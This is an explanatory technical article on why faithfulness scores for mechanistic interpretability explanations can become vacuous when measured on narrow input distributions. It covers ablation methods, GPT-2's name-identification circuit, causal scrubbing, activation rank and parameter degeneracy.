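# Why interpretability explanations become vacuous when tested on narrow input distributions

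## What does it mean for an explanation of a neural network to be faithful?

A neural network is a very large arithmetic function whose numbers come from training rather than from a designer's plan. The people who train one can inspect every number and still not know how it does any particular thing. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out by producing explanations, which are simpler accounts of a network, or of one of its parts, that predict what the network does. An explanation can be a list of the components that matter for some behaviour, or an algorithm in plain words.

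An explanation is faithful when its predictions agree with the network's behaviour. Fidelity, which many papers call "faithfulness", is the measured degree of that agreement. Researchers measure it by running the network on inputs they choose. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network partly as the ability to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs". Many published scores come from a much smaller set of inputs, often a few hundred sentences with the same structure. On a set like that, a wrong explanation can match the network as well as the right one.

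### A circuit for choosing a name

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a number, the logit, for every token that could come next. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it. The model works in successive layers and computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each layer and token position. In a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP, a block of neurons that works on each position separately. Both add their results to a running sum that later layers take as input. A circuit is a subset of these components and their connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour.

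The most studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters and twelve layers of twelve attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because the model has to name the recipient. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most widely used task in the search for circuits.

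Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates instead of collecting them from real text. They filled the slots with random first names from a list of 100, and with places and objects from a short list of common words. Each template has two versions, one that names the receiver first ("Mary and John ... John") and one that names the giver first ("John and Mary ... John"). Their main metric was the logit difference, which is the receiver's logit minus the giver's. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56 and was positive 99.3% of the time.

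Their explanation has three steps: find the names in the sentence, strike out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. They attributed these steps to 26 attention heads. Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John" and detect that the name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads (S for the subject, John) carry that information to the end of the prompt, where it steers the Name Mover Heads away from "John". The Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Some heads push the output away from the right answer. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because a group of backup heads took over.

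### Three ways to remove a component

If 26 heads are enough to perform the task, the model should still prefer "Mary" with the other heads switched off. Switching off a component is called ablation. The component's activation can't simply be absent, so the experimenter has to replace it with something, and the scores are very sensitive to the choice of replacement.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the usual output as a constant offset; Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average activation over a set of reference inputs. Resample ablation uses its activation on one other input, typically a copy of the prompt with the crucial words changed. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*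 that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs, so whatever is constant across them stays in the network.

In the name task, every reference prompt stops where a name should follow, so the ablated heads still carry that information and the circuit's 26 heads never have to compute it. Wang and colleagues guarded against a worse problem by averaging over prompts with three unrelated names in the same templates. Averaging over the original prompts would also have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which the circuit is supposed to detect. They left the MLPs running throughout, so the circuit can also use everything the MLPs compute.

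Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. Someone who wants the circuit to include the machinery that decides to output a name should use zero ablation, and someone who takes that decision as given should use mean ablation. They show the same thing in a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew in advance because its weights were compiled from a program. The only useful information one of its connections supplies is the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling the connection preserves them and makes it look dispensable, while zeroing it removes them and makes it look essential.

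Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues retested it by ablating individual connections instead of whole heads, at the token positions the circuit specifies, and the median was well above 100%. Replacing mean ablation with resampling lowered the scores. A fidelity score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the ablation method.

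### Fidelity on a distribution

Write $M(x)$ for the network's output on an input $x$, and $\hat{M}(x)$ for the output that the explanation predicts. For a circuit, $\hat{M}(x)$ is what comes out when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Let $s$ be some score of agreement between two outputs, and let $D$ be a probability distribution over inputs. Then

$$\text{fidelity}(\hat{M}, D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\, s\big(M(x), \hat{M}(x)\big) \right]$$

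To measure fidelity, we draw many inputs from $D$, compare the explanation's output with the network's on each one, and average the results. Fidelity is therefore always relative to a distribution, and the same explanation of the same network can score well on one distribution and badly on another.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a toy network whose input is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Two internal nodes each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Suppose we explain this network with an empty circuit, which contains no nodes. Both nodes are then set to zero and the output is always 0, so the circuit is wrong exactly when the input is 1, and its error rate is $p$. For the same network, the empty circuit's output is right half the time if half the inputs are 1, and 99% of the time if one input in a hundred is 1.

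The effect is milder for the name circuit. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and the ablation fixed, split the prompts by word order, and found that the circuit scored consistently higher on prompts that name the giver first. The 87% is therefore an average over the two kinds of prompt, weighted by their share of the test set.

It is also a ratio of averages, which differs slightly from the formula above. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit difference over all prompts, getting 3.56 for the full model and 0.46 less for the circuit. With this method, overshoots on some prompts can cancel undershoots on others. When Miller and colleagues scored prompts individually, the scores varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) likewise warns that aggregate scores can mask failures on individual inputs. There is some disagreement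 about how much this matters. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes most bad single-prompt scores to an interaction between the measure and the importance scores that rank the connections, rather than to important connections missing from the circuit.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer. Explanatory faithfulness is a stricter standard, and a better one for anyone who cares about mechanism, but it still depends on $D$. They define it "over some data distribution D", so an explanation can match the model at every layer on one set of inputs and fail to match it on another.

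### The inputs in the test and the inputs in the world

In practice, $D$ is nearly always the evaluation distribution, the inputs used to score the explanation. The operating distribution, by contrast, is the inputs the network receives in training or use, in their real proportions. GPT-2 learned from web pages, and very little of that text describes one person handing another a drink at a store. An ordinary fidelity score does not measure coverage, the share of the operating distribution to which an explanation applies.

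The usual method of finding circuits introduces this gap at the start. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes a "task" as having no formal specification, with a dataset standing in for it. An algorithm scores each connection on each example, averages the scores, and keeps the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reaches a target fidelity, generally at least 80%, on held-out prompts. If those prompts come from the same templates, the test can detect a circuit that depends on particular examples but not one that depends on the templates.

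Wang and colleagues did test their explanation outside their templates once. The three-step algorithm gives no answer when both names occur twice, so they created this case by inserting a sentence about Mary between the two clauses. The average logit difference dropped from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. A control sentence about John did not hurt performance. This is evidence for the explanation, because it predicted a weakness in the model on inputs that were not used to find the explanation. The circuit analysis carried over less well. On the new prompts, the S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary", which they had not done on either of the original prompt sets, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not cover this behaviour.

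### Loss recovered

Another common score comes from work on sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary and then rebuild the activation from those features. To test whether the rebuilt activation preserves the information the language model needs, researchers put it back into the model and measure how much the loss increases. The loss is the model's average penalty for giving low probability to the actual next token. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) sets out the calculation as three runs on a given dataset: one with the original activations, one with the reconstructed ones, and one with zeros.

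$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose the loss is 3.0 with the original activations, 3.4 with reconstructed activations, and 11.0 with zeros. Then the explanation recovers (11.0 − 3.4) / (11.0 − 3.0) = 7.6 / 8.0, or 95%. A perfect reconstruction would get 100%, and an autoencoder that always outputs zeros would get 0%.

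The 95% is high largely because the baseline is so bad. If the ablation raised the loss only to 5.0, the same reconstruction would recover 1.6 / 2.0, or 80%, although it adds 0.4 to the model's loss in both cases. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that an autoencoder with 16 million features, inserted into GPT-4, scored 98.2% against the zero baseline, yet the resulting loss was that expected of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. All three losses are averages over a dataset, so $D$ affects both the numerator and the denominator.

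Circuit scores often have the same form. Rai and colleagues assign 0 to the fully ablated model and 1 to the full model, using the logit difference instead of the loss. A circuit scores outside that range if it does better than the full model or worse than the fully ablated one.

### False, incomplete and vacuous

A fidelity score is vacuous if a wrong or empty explanation would have scored as well.

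The rule "output the first name in the sentence" is a bad account of GPT-2, but on prompts that name the receiver first, it always gives the same answer as the three-step algorithm. A researcher who tested only on such prompts would find that both rules agree with the model almost perfectly, so the score would be vacuous even for the better rule. On an even mixture of the two word orders, the first-name rule's agreement drops to about half, so a high score is some evidence that an explanation is faithful. Wang and colleagues used both orders, so their prompts rule out this particular rival.

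Vacuity is thus a property of the score and the test behind it, whereas an explanation is false if it misdescribes what the network does, whatever it scored. An explanation can be true even if its score is vacuous, and a false explanation can fail a good test, in which case its score is not vacuous.

An incomplete explanation may be correct about what it includes, but it omits something the network uses. In the toy network with two copying nodes, a circuit containing just one of them reproduces every output but misses half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues looked for omissions by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checking whether their logit differences stayed close. They did for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal produced a gap of as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

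In the same study, a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the correct answer came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. On fidelity alone, the simpler circuit looks at least as good. The 26-head circuit's 87% score is therefore vacuous as evidence that the additional heads belong in the explanation, even if it is decent evidence against many other sets of heads.

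Narrow inputs are not the only cause of vacuous explanations. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) note that an autoencoder with unlimited features and only one active at a time could in theory rebuild activations perfectly and offer no insight into the model. Such an autoencoder would be a lookup table. They consider the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity necessary but not sufficient for judging an autoencoder.

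Researchers can find out how well a worthless explanation scores by running a null comparison, which applies the same method to a random network or a meaningless task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found regions of a dead fish that seemed to respond to photographs of people. The paper tests probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. On 1,000 sentences from film reviews, probes for positive or negative sentiment beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but did not do significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech did beat the random copies in BERT's middle layers, though by much less than they beat random guessing.

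## How does shrinking the set of test inputs raise the score?

One example is a network that computes $x_1$ AND $x_2$, where each input is either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The table compares the network with three wrong explanations, each a short rule for predicting its output.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Network | Rule "$x_1$" | Rule "$x_2$" | Rule "$x_1$ OR $x_2$" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
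| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If all four inputs are equally common, the rule "$x_1$" agrees with the network 75% of the time. Its one mistake is in the third row, where $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0, so the rule scores perfectly on any test set without that row.

### Constants and coincidences

One way to lose the third row is to test only on inputs where $x_2$ is 1. The network still uses $x_2$, but $x_2$ has become a constant, and an explanation can leave out a constant without making any errors. The score starts climbing well before $x_2$ stops varying. Suppose $x_1$ is 1 half the time and $x_2$ is independently 1 with probability $q$. The rule "$x_1$" then agrees with the network with probability

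$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+q)$$

which is 75% at $q = 0.5$, 95% at $q = 0.9$ and 99% at $q = 0.98$. A researcher whose test set has $x_2 = 0$ in one input out of fifty would report 99% for an explanation that ignores one of the network's two inputs. In a language model, similar prompts also confine the activations to fewer directions, which gives an explainer still more ways to fit them.

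If $x_1$ and $x_2$ both vary but are always equal, the third row also disappears, leaving only the first and last. Of the 16 possible rules for turning two binary inputs into one binary output, only "$x_1$", "$x_2$", "AND" and "OR" score 100% on these two rows. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because it only repeats them. Correlated inputs are also why the rule "output the first name" succeeds on receiver-first prompts, and a circuit can rely on such correlations between names just as a rule can.

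### Mechanisms that stay idle

Some parts of a network do nothing except on particular inputs. For example, a network might output $x_1$ unless twenty other inputs are all 1, in which case it outputs 0. Even if all twenty vary freely in a random test set, they are all 1 only about once in a million inputs. The rule "$x_1$" makes no mistakes on a test set that doesn't include such a case.

The backup heads in GPT-2's name circuit are hard to find for a similar reason. They take over only when the Name Mover Heads stop working, so switching off one head at a time is not a good way to detect them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scores methods by how reliably they rank true backup heads above other heads, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Switching off one head at a time scored between 0.603 and 0.753, depending on the replacement value. A ranking that accounts for what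 else is switched off scored between 0.941 and 0.974.

Ordinary changes of wording can also leave a mechanism unused. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* looks for a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 sentences that test subject-verb agreement. The circuits fall into two groups according to the sentence template. They overlap substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups, so a test set built from one group's templates would provide almost no evidence about the other group's circuits.

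### Lookup tables

A lookup table lists inputs beside their outputs and predicts by finding the right row. A complete table is normally too long to serve as an explanation. For a network with twenty binary inputs, it has 1,048,576 rows. On a test set of thirty inputs, a table with thirty rows scores 100%, and it may be shorter than a correct description of the mechanism. If it is, anyone choosing an explanation by fidelity and simplicity would choose the table. Held-out inputs can show that the table fails to generalize only if they differ from the inputs it already contains, and in a very uniform test set many of them won't.

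### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, proposed a mechanical test of a whole explanation to replace researchers' ad hoc checks. The researcher states which component computes what. The test then swaps activations between inputs in every way that should be harmless if the explanation is right.

Suppose a network reads three numbers. According to the explanation, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second number, and D checks whether either condition holds. The third number and a further component, C, don't matter. The test goes as follows:

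1. Pick a reference input at random from the dataset, say (5, 6, 7).
2. Start at the output and work backwards. D should be true for the reference input, so pick a random input for which it is also true, say (8, 0, 4), and use that input to compute D.
3. Do the same for the components that feed into D. For A, pick any input whose first number is greater than 3, and for B, separately, any input whose second number is not.
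4. For everything that supposedly doesn't matter, such as C, use the activation from a random input.
5. Run the network with all these replacements in place, record the loss, and repeat many times. If the explanation is right, the average loss should match the original network's.

This test is demanding because a single run can combine activations from dozens of inputs, but those inputs all come from the same dataset. For the AND network, testing the explanation that only $x_1$ matters means replacing $x_2$ with its value from a random input. If the dataset contains all four rows, the output is right only 75% of the time. If $x_2$ is always 1 in the dataset, each swap replaces a 1 with another 1, and the explanation scores 100%.

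The test works better when $x_1$ always equals $x_2$. A researcher can take $x_2 = 0$ from the input (0, 0) and insert it into a run where $x_1$ is 1, which recreates the missing third row inside the network and lowers agreement to 75%. This works only if the network carries $x_1$ and $x_2$ along separate paths and the researcher knows where those paths are. For claims about what a single component represents, Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't distinguish between two perfectly correlated features. Inputs that agree on one feature also agree on the other, so labeling the component with either feature permits the same swaps.

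An explanation can also go untested when only one input in the dataset has the property it mentions. Redwood Research's example is a text with particular names at particular token positions, and the web probably contains just one such text. The activation can then be replaced only with itself, so the swap tests nothing. This is more common in small datasets. In the extreme case, an explanation that assigns every component a different value for every input passes automatically.

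An explanation like that is a lookup table, which the appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* explicitly allows. Researchers may rewrite the network or the explanation as any function that gives the same results on every input in the dataset, and a lookup table always does. If the network makes no errors, its loss is zero on every input, so even the constant function "0" is a valid rewrite of what they are trying to explain. The appendix defends this by arguing that the method is meant to check whether an interpretation is faithful, and that ensuring it is mechanistic is a separate job. Redwood Research prefers more specific explanations, other things being equal, but does not define specificity.

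Vague explanations get better scores. Redwood Research tested three claims about a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. One pair of claims recovered 88% of the model's performance and another pair recovered 84%, but all three together recovered 72%. In a second study, on how a two-layer model continues a repeated sequence, the initial explanation recovered 35%. It recovered 86% after the researchers let information flow through more paths. Buck Shlegeris, one of the authors, later wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret these percentages.

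### False positives on synthetic graphs

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on small hand-built computations, where the correct explanation is known. The method performed well on a network that adds four digits in a fixed order. Correct explanations had a loss of 0, random labels had a loss of 68.2, and the loss generally increased as the proposed order of addition became more wrong.

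Comparing average error before and after scrubbing failed to expose a false explanation of a network that was supposed to compute XOR (1 if exactly one of two bits is 1) but actually returned the first bit. The false explanation was that it returned the second bit. The average error was 0.50 for the original network and 0.51 for the scrubbed one. The original network was always right on two of the four inputs and always wrong on the other two. Scrubbing made the first bit random, so the network became right half the time on each of the four inputs, and the average barely changed.

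Guessing would also have scored 0.50 there, so a second example used a network that does much better than chance. The network adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is either 1 or −1, and then mistakenly adds 2. The false explanation was that the last number doesn't matter. The original network is off by 2 every time. After scrubbing, the error is 0 in a quarter of cases, 4 in another quarter and 2 in the rest, so the average is still 2. Random labels would have given an average error of 6.

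The paper makes no claim about how often this happens in trained networks, but suggests it happens mainly where the network performs badly on the task. This problem differs from that of a narrow test set, because the XOR dataset already contained every possible input and could not be widened. Looking at the errors on individual inputs would have exposed the flaws in both explanations.

Individual errors can't distinguish an algorithm from a lookup table or any other function that gives the same outputs on the whole test set. These functions may give different outputs on other inputs, so *Practical Pitfalls* describes an interpretation as "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

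### Three choices behind a score

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) presents a framework that helps separate these problems. The framework concerns explanations of single predictions, such as which parts of a loan application led to a refusal. Scoring the faithfulness of such an explanation involves three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original (the comparison distribution), what counts as a good result in each comparison (the assessment), and how to combine the results into one number (the aggregation).

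Shanklin and colleagues show that eight published criteria fit this scheme, and that the choices can change which explanation is rated best. In their example, a model gives a score of 20 to an input with four features. Three explanations each assign an importance to every feature, but they differ in which two features are ranked highest.

| Top two features | Error in predicting the effect of removing each feature (lower is better) | Score lost when keeping only the top two (lower is better) | Score lost when removing the top two (higher is better) |
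|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three criteria ranks a different explanation of the same prediction highest. Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of them is the true measure of faithfulness, because they test different claims. One tests whether the explanation's numbers predict the effect of each feature, another whether the top features are enough, and the third whether the model depends on those features. Choosing a criterion therefore requires deciding which claim the explanation is supposed to make.

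The framework doesn't cover circuits, but the same choices arise for them. Removing rows from the AND table changes the comparisons, whereas the XOR failure comes from the aggregation. A better assessment, such as comparing full output probabilities instead of just the top answer, would not restore a missing row.

### Where the replacements come from

A circuit test also uses a second distribution to supply the replacement activations, and this one can be narrow even if the test inputs are varied. Suppose again that $x_2$ is 1 in every test input, and that someone proposes a circuit for the AND network that omits the component carrying $x_2$. With the same circuit and test inputs, the score is 100% if the replacement for that component comes from those inputs, 75% if it is drawn from all four rows, and 50% if it is zero.

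Miller and colleagues documented this sensitivity in 2024. They list six decisions in an ablation experiment, including whether to ablate components or connections, what to replace them with, and which token positions to ablate. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had made the same set of choices. They also found that ablating at every token position lowered the name circuit's scores. Averaging the replacement activations over more prompts raised them, probably because an average over a few prompts still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers.

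Averaging the single-prompt percentages also gave a much higher figure than taking the ratio of averages. *Demystifying Variance* traces the most extreme percentages to prompts where the model itself scores the two answers almost equally, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero.

The choice of replacement also affects which circuits researchers find. Miller and colleagues re-examined three search algorithms that had failed to fully recover the known circuits in two tiny transformers. The algorithms used resample ablation, but the circuits treated as correct were based on zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used resample ablation for both and had all three algorithms ablate connections, each algorithm recovered the circuits perfectly.

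Newer models show the same sensitivity. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) finds circuits with resample ablation, then retests them with mean ablation. On a task of completing Python documentation, accuracy fell to 0.00 for circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B but was still 0.92 for one in Llama-3.2-1B.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether this could lead researchers to pick the wrong circuit. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size and counted how often the circuit that performed worse on new prompts got the better fidelity score. On a task where the model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, this happened in 4.4% of pairs with resample ablation and 53.4% with zero ablation. But zero ablation isn't always the worst choice. When they compared the published name circuit with edited versions of it, the worse circuit got the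 better score 33.9% of the time with mean ablation and 3.9% with zero ablation.

These figures somewhat overstate how well resample ablation does, because Geng and colleagues also used it to measure performance on the new prompts. A second experiment gives better evidence about the cause. They took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and put some of the model's original activations back in place of the replacements, leaving the circuits unchanged. With up to 50 attempts per pair, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking in 96 cases, and the correction also held on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

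The method used to construct altered inputs does not always change the conclusion. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares four methods on models trained on protein sequences and finds that the choice affected the size of the circuit more than the underlying mechanism.

The broadest natural source of replacement activations is the model's training data. With replacements drawn from it, a component counts as irrelevant only if its activation from any training text would work equally well. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that, in early experiments, this test was much harder to pass than mean ablation, even without the rest of causal scrubbing. The study used mean ablation to validate its circuits and describes the resulting loss of faithfulness as "not so bad".

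## What does low activation rank let an explanation get away with?

Ten prompts produce at most ten different activations at a given layer and token position. In GPT-2 small, each activation is a list of 768 numbers. Ten activations span at most ten of those 768 dimensions, so they leave at least 758 untested and reveal little about how the model would treat other activations.

The count depends on rank, the number of independent directions in a set of vectors. A vector adds to the rank only if it isn't a combination of the others. The vectors (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3) have rank 2, because the third is the sum of the first two. Their combinations fill a plane, called their span. The activation rank of a test set is the rank of the activations it produces at one place in the network. This rank can't exceed the number of distinct activations or the number of dimensions in each activation.

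Templates can keep the rank low however many prompts there are. In GPT-2, the activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. If every prompt starts with "When", the activation at the first position is always the same, so the rank there is 1. If one of 100 names comes next, the rank at that position is at most 100. The rank can be higher at later positions, where more combinations of preceding tokens are possible.

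### Wrong weights with perfect scores

Suppose part of a network computes $2a + 3b$ from an activation $(a, b)$, and $a$ equals $b$ on every test input. Any explanation whose two weights add up to 5 then gives the right answer on every test input, including $5a$, $5b$ and $100a - 95b$. On the activation (1, 0), the network's output is 2, but these three explanations predict 5, 0 and 100.

The same thing happens in a full layer. Let $W$ be a matrix with $m$ rows and $d$ columns, which turns an activation $x$ of $d$ numbers into $m$ new ones. Suppose the test activations span $r$ of the $d$ dimensions. Another matrix $W'$ matches the network on all of them if $(W' - W)x = 0$ for every $x$ in that span. Each row of the difference must therefore be perpendicular to the span, which leaves it $d - r$ dimensions to vary in. With $m$ rows, an explainer has $m(d - r)$ degrees of freedom. The matrices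 that score perfectly are exactly those of the form

$$W' = W + A(I - P)$$

where $P$ projects a vector onto the span, $I$ leaves it unchanged, and $A$ is any $m$-by-$d$ matrix at all. For a test activation, $(I - P)x$ is zero, so the choice of $A$ makes no difference.

The first matrix in each of GPT-2 small's MLPs is 3,072 by 768, so it has 2,359,296 weights. Ten independent activations impose 10 × 3,072 = 30,720 constraints, about 1.3% of the number of weights. An explanation tested only on those activations could score 100% and still be wrong about almost everything the matrix does. It would take 768 independent activations to determine the matrix completely.

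Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this. Among the matrices that match $W$ on the test set, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights is $WP$, which maps every direction orthogonal to the test activations to zero.

An explanation can even get the type of computation wrong. If the test activations are linearly independent, then for any set of outputs, some matrix maps the activations to those outputs, even if a nonlinear block produced them. The explanation "this MLP is a linear map" would therefore score 100% on ten linearly independent activations. With one test activation $x$ and a final output $y$, the rank-1 matrix $yx^\top / (x^\top x)$ reproduces everything the rest of the network does to $x$. For the same reason, a probe can fit arbitrary labels when it has few enough examples.

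### "Ten directions recover everything"

Low rank also produces misleading evidence that a model uses only a few directions. To test such a claim, researchers project the model's activations onto those directions, discard the rest, and check whether the model still behaves the same way. But if they keep all $r$ dimensions that the test activations span, the projection $P$ leaves every test activation $x$ unchanged ($Px = x$), so the output can't change.

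Ten directions are enough to reconstruct any ten activations exactly, even in a network with random weights. A null comparison would therefore also score 100%, so the result is no evidence of what the network learned.

Researchers usually choose the directions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Ten activations vary around their average in at most nine directions, so nine components plus the average reconstruct them perfectly. Activations from ordinary text are much harder to reconstruct. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* describes autoencoders with about 25,000 features each, trained on 300 million tokens of web text. The layer 10 autoencoder used an average of 54 features per token and explained only 91% of the variance in the activations.

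### Counting the parameters that matter

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend this kind of counting to a whole network. They start with the behavioural loss, which compares the network's actual parameters $\theta^*$ with some other setting $\theta$ on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of $n$ inputs:

$$L_B(\theta \mid \theta^*, \mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta^*}(x) \rVert^2$$

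This is the average squared difference between the two sets of outputs, and it is zero only if the outputs agree on every input in $\mathcal{D}$. Comparing ordinary training loss is less strict, because two networks can make different mistakes and still have the same average loss, as in the XOR example from causal scrubbing.

To find which parameter changes leave the behavioural loss at zero, we can start with the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which mainly determines the shape of the loss near $\theta^*$. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian measures how sharply the loss curves along a particular direction in parameter space. If the eigenvalue is large, a small step in that direction changes the outputs a lot. If it is zero, the loss has no curvature in that direction at $\theta^*$.

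Each direction missing from the activations produces $m$ zero eigenvalues, one for each row of the next matrix. Suppose some weighted sum of the activation's entries, with weights $c$, is zero on every input in $\mathcal{D}$. Then adding a multiple of $c$ to any row of the next matrix doesn't change the matrix's output on those inputs. The $d - r$ missing directions therefore give $m(d - r)$ zero eigenvalues, the same number as before. In the GPT-2 layer with ten activations, that is 2,328,576.

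These directions really are free, but a zero eigenvalue doesn't always mean that a parameter is irrelevant. The loss $w^4$ has a second derivative of zero at $w = 0$, yet changing $w$ does increase it. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore measure volume. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the region around $\theta^*$ in which the behavioural loss stays below $\epsilon$. The effective parameter count is

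$$N_{\text{eff}}(\epsilon) = 2\,\epsilon\,\frac{d}{d\epsilon} \log V(\epsilon)$$

With one parameter and a loss of $w^2$, the region runs from $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so its volume grows as $\epsilon^{1/2}$ and the count is 1. For $w^4$, the volume grows as $\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the count is ½. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to the count.

The tolerance $\epsilon$ is needed because activations from a large dataset are never exactly low-rank. If they extend by only 0.01 on average in some direction, changing a weight by 1 along that direction adds only about 0.01², or 0.0001, to the squared error in the layer's output. Bushnaq and colleagues consider how to choose $\epsilon$ an open problem. For comparing networks that differ only in their random starting point, they suggest a tolerance about as large as the variation between those networks.

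Calculating activation rank on the training set helps us find and remove parameters that the network never uses. On a narrow evaluation set, the same calculation would lead us to also remove parameters that the network needs for other inputs.

Bushnaq and colleagues consider the worry that a free direction might matter on new inputs. They answer that weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, pushes unused weights towards zero, so the network learns to ignore directions that its training data never contained. That argument is reasonable for a training set, but it doesn't carry over to ten prompts. The 758 directions missing from those prompts may well occur elsewhere in the training data, in which case the weights that read them are not close to zero.

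Narrow inputs can also leave parameters undetermined in other ways. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If all the neurons in a layer switch on and off together across the test inputs, the outputs depend only on the product of the matrices before and after them. Similarly, if two attention heads in the same layer attend to the same positions on every test input, changing the parameters can move work from one head to the other without changing the output.

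An explanation can therefore match a model's outputs without matching its weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* and propose splitting the weights into components that must add up to the original weights. This requirement excludes a substitute such as $W + A(I - P)$, even if it makes no errors on the test inputs. The data still influence the result, because the components are also optimized so that as few as possible are used on each training input. Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy models, and the interpretability company Goodfire later applied a method of this kind to a language model.

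### The same component on different data

How many of a component's weights matter depends on the data, and Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, developed a way to measure this. They hold the rest of the network fixed, vary the weights of one component $C$, and record how the ordinary next-token loss changes on a chosen data distribution $q'$. Let $\text{vol}(t)$ be the volume of weight settings near the originals for which that loss moves by less than $t$. The data-refined learning coefficient of the component is

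$$\lambda(C, q') = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \frac{\text{vol}(t/2)}{\text{vol}(t)}$$

The coefficient measures how much the volume shrinks when the tolerance is halved. If $k$ weights matter in the simple quadratic way and the others don't matter at all, the volume shrinks by a factor of $2^{k/2}$ and the coefficient is $k/2$.

They applied this to a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Two of its heads were induction heads, which continue sequences that have already occurred in the text. At the end of training, the two had almost identical coefficients on the full training data. On GitHub code, one had a clearly higher coefficient, which suggested that it had specialised in patterns common in code. Ablation supported this, as the predictions that worsened most without that head tended to involve punctuation and special characters. Heads that had mostly memorised common phrases had lower coefficients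 on code than on the full data, so a test on code alone would constrain an explanation of them less.

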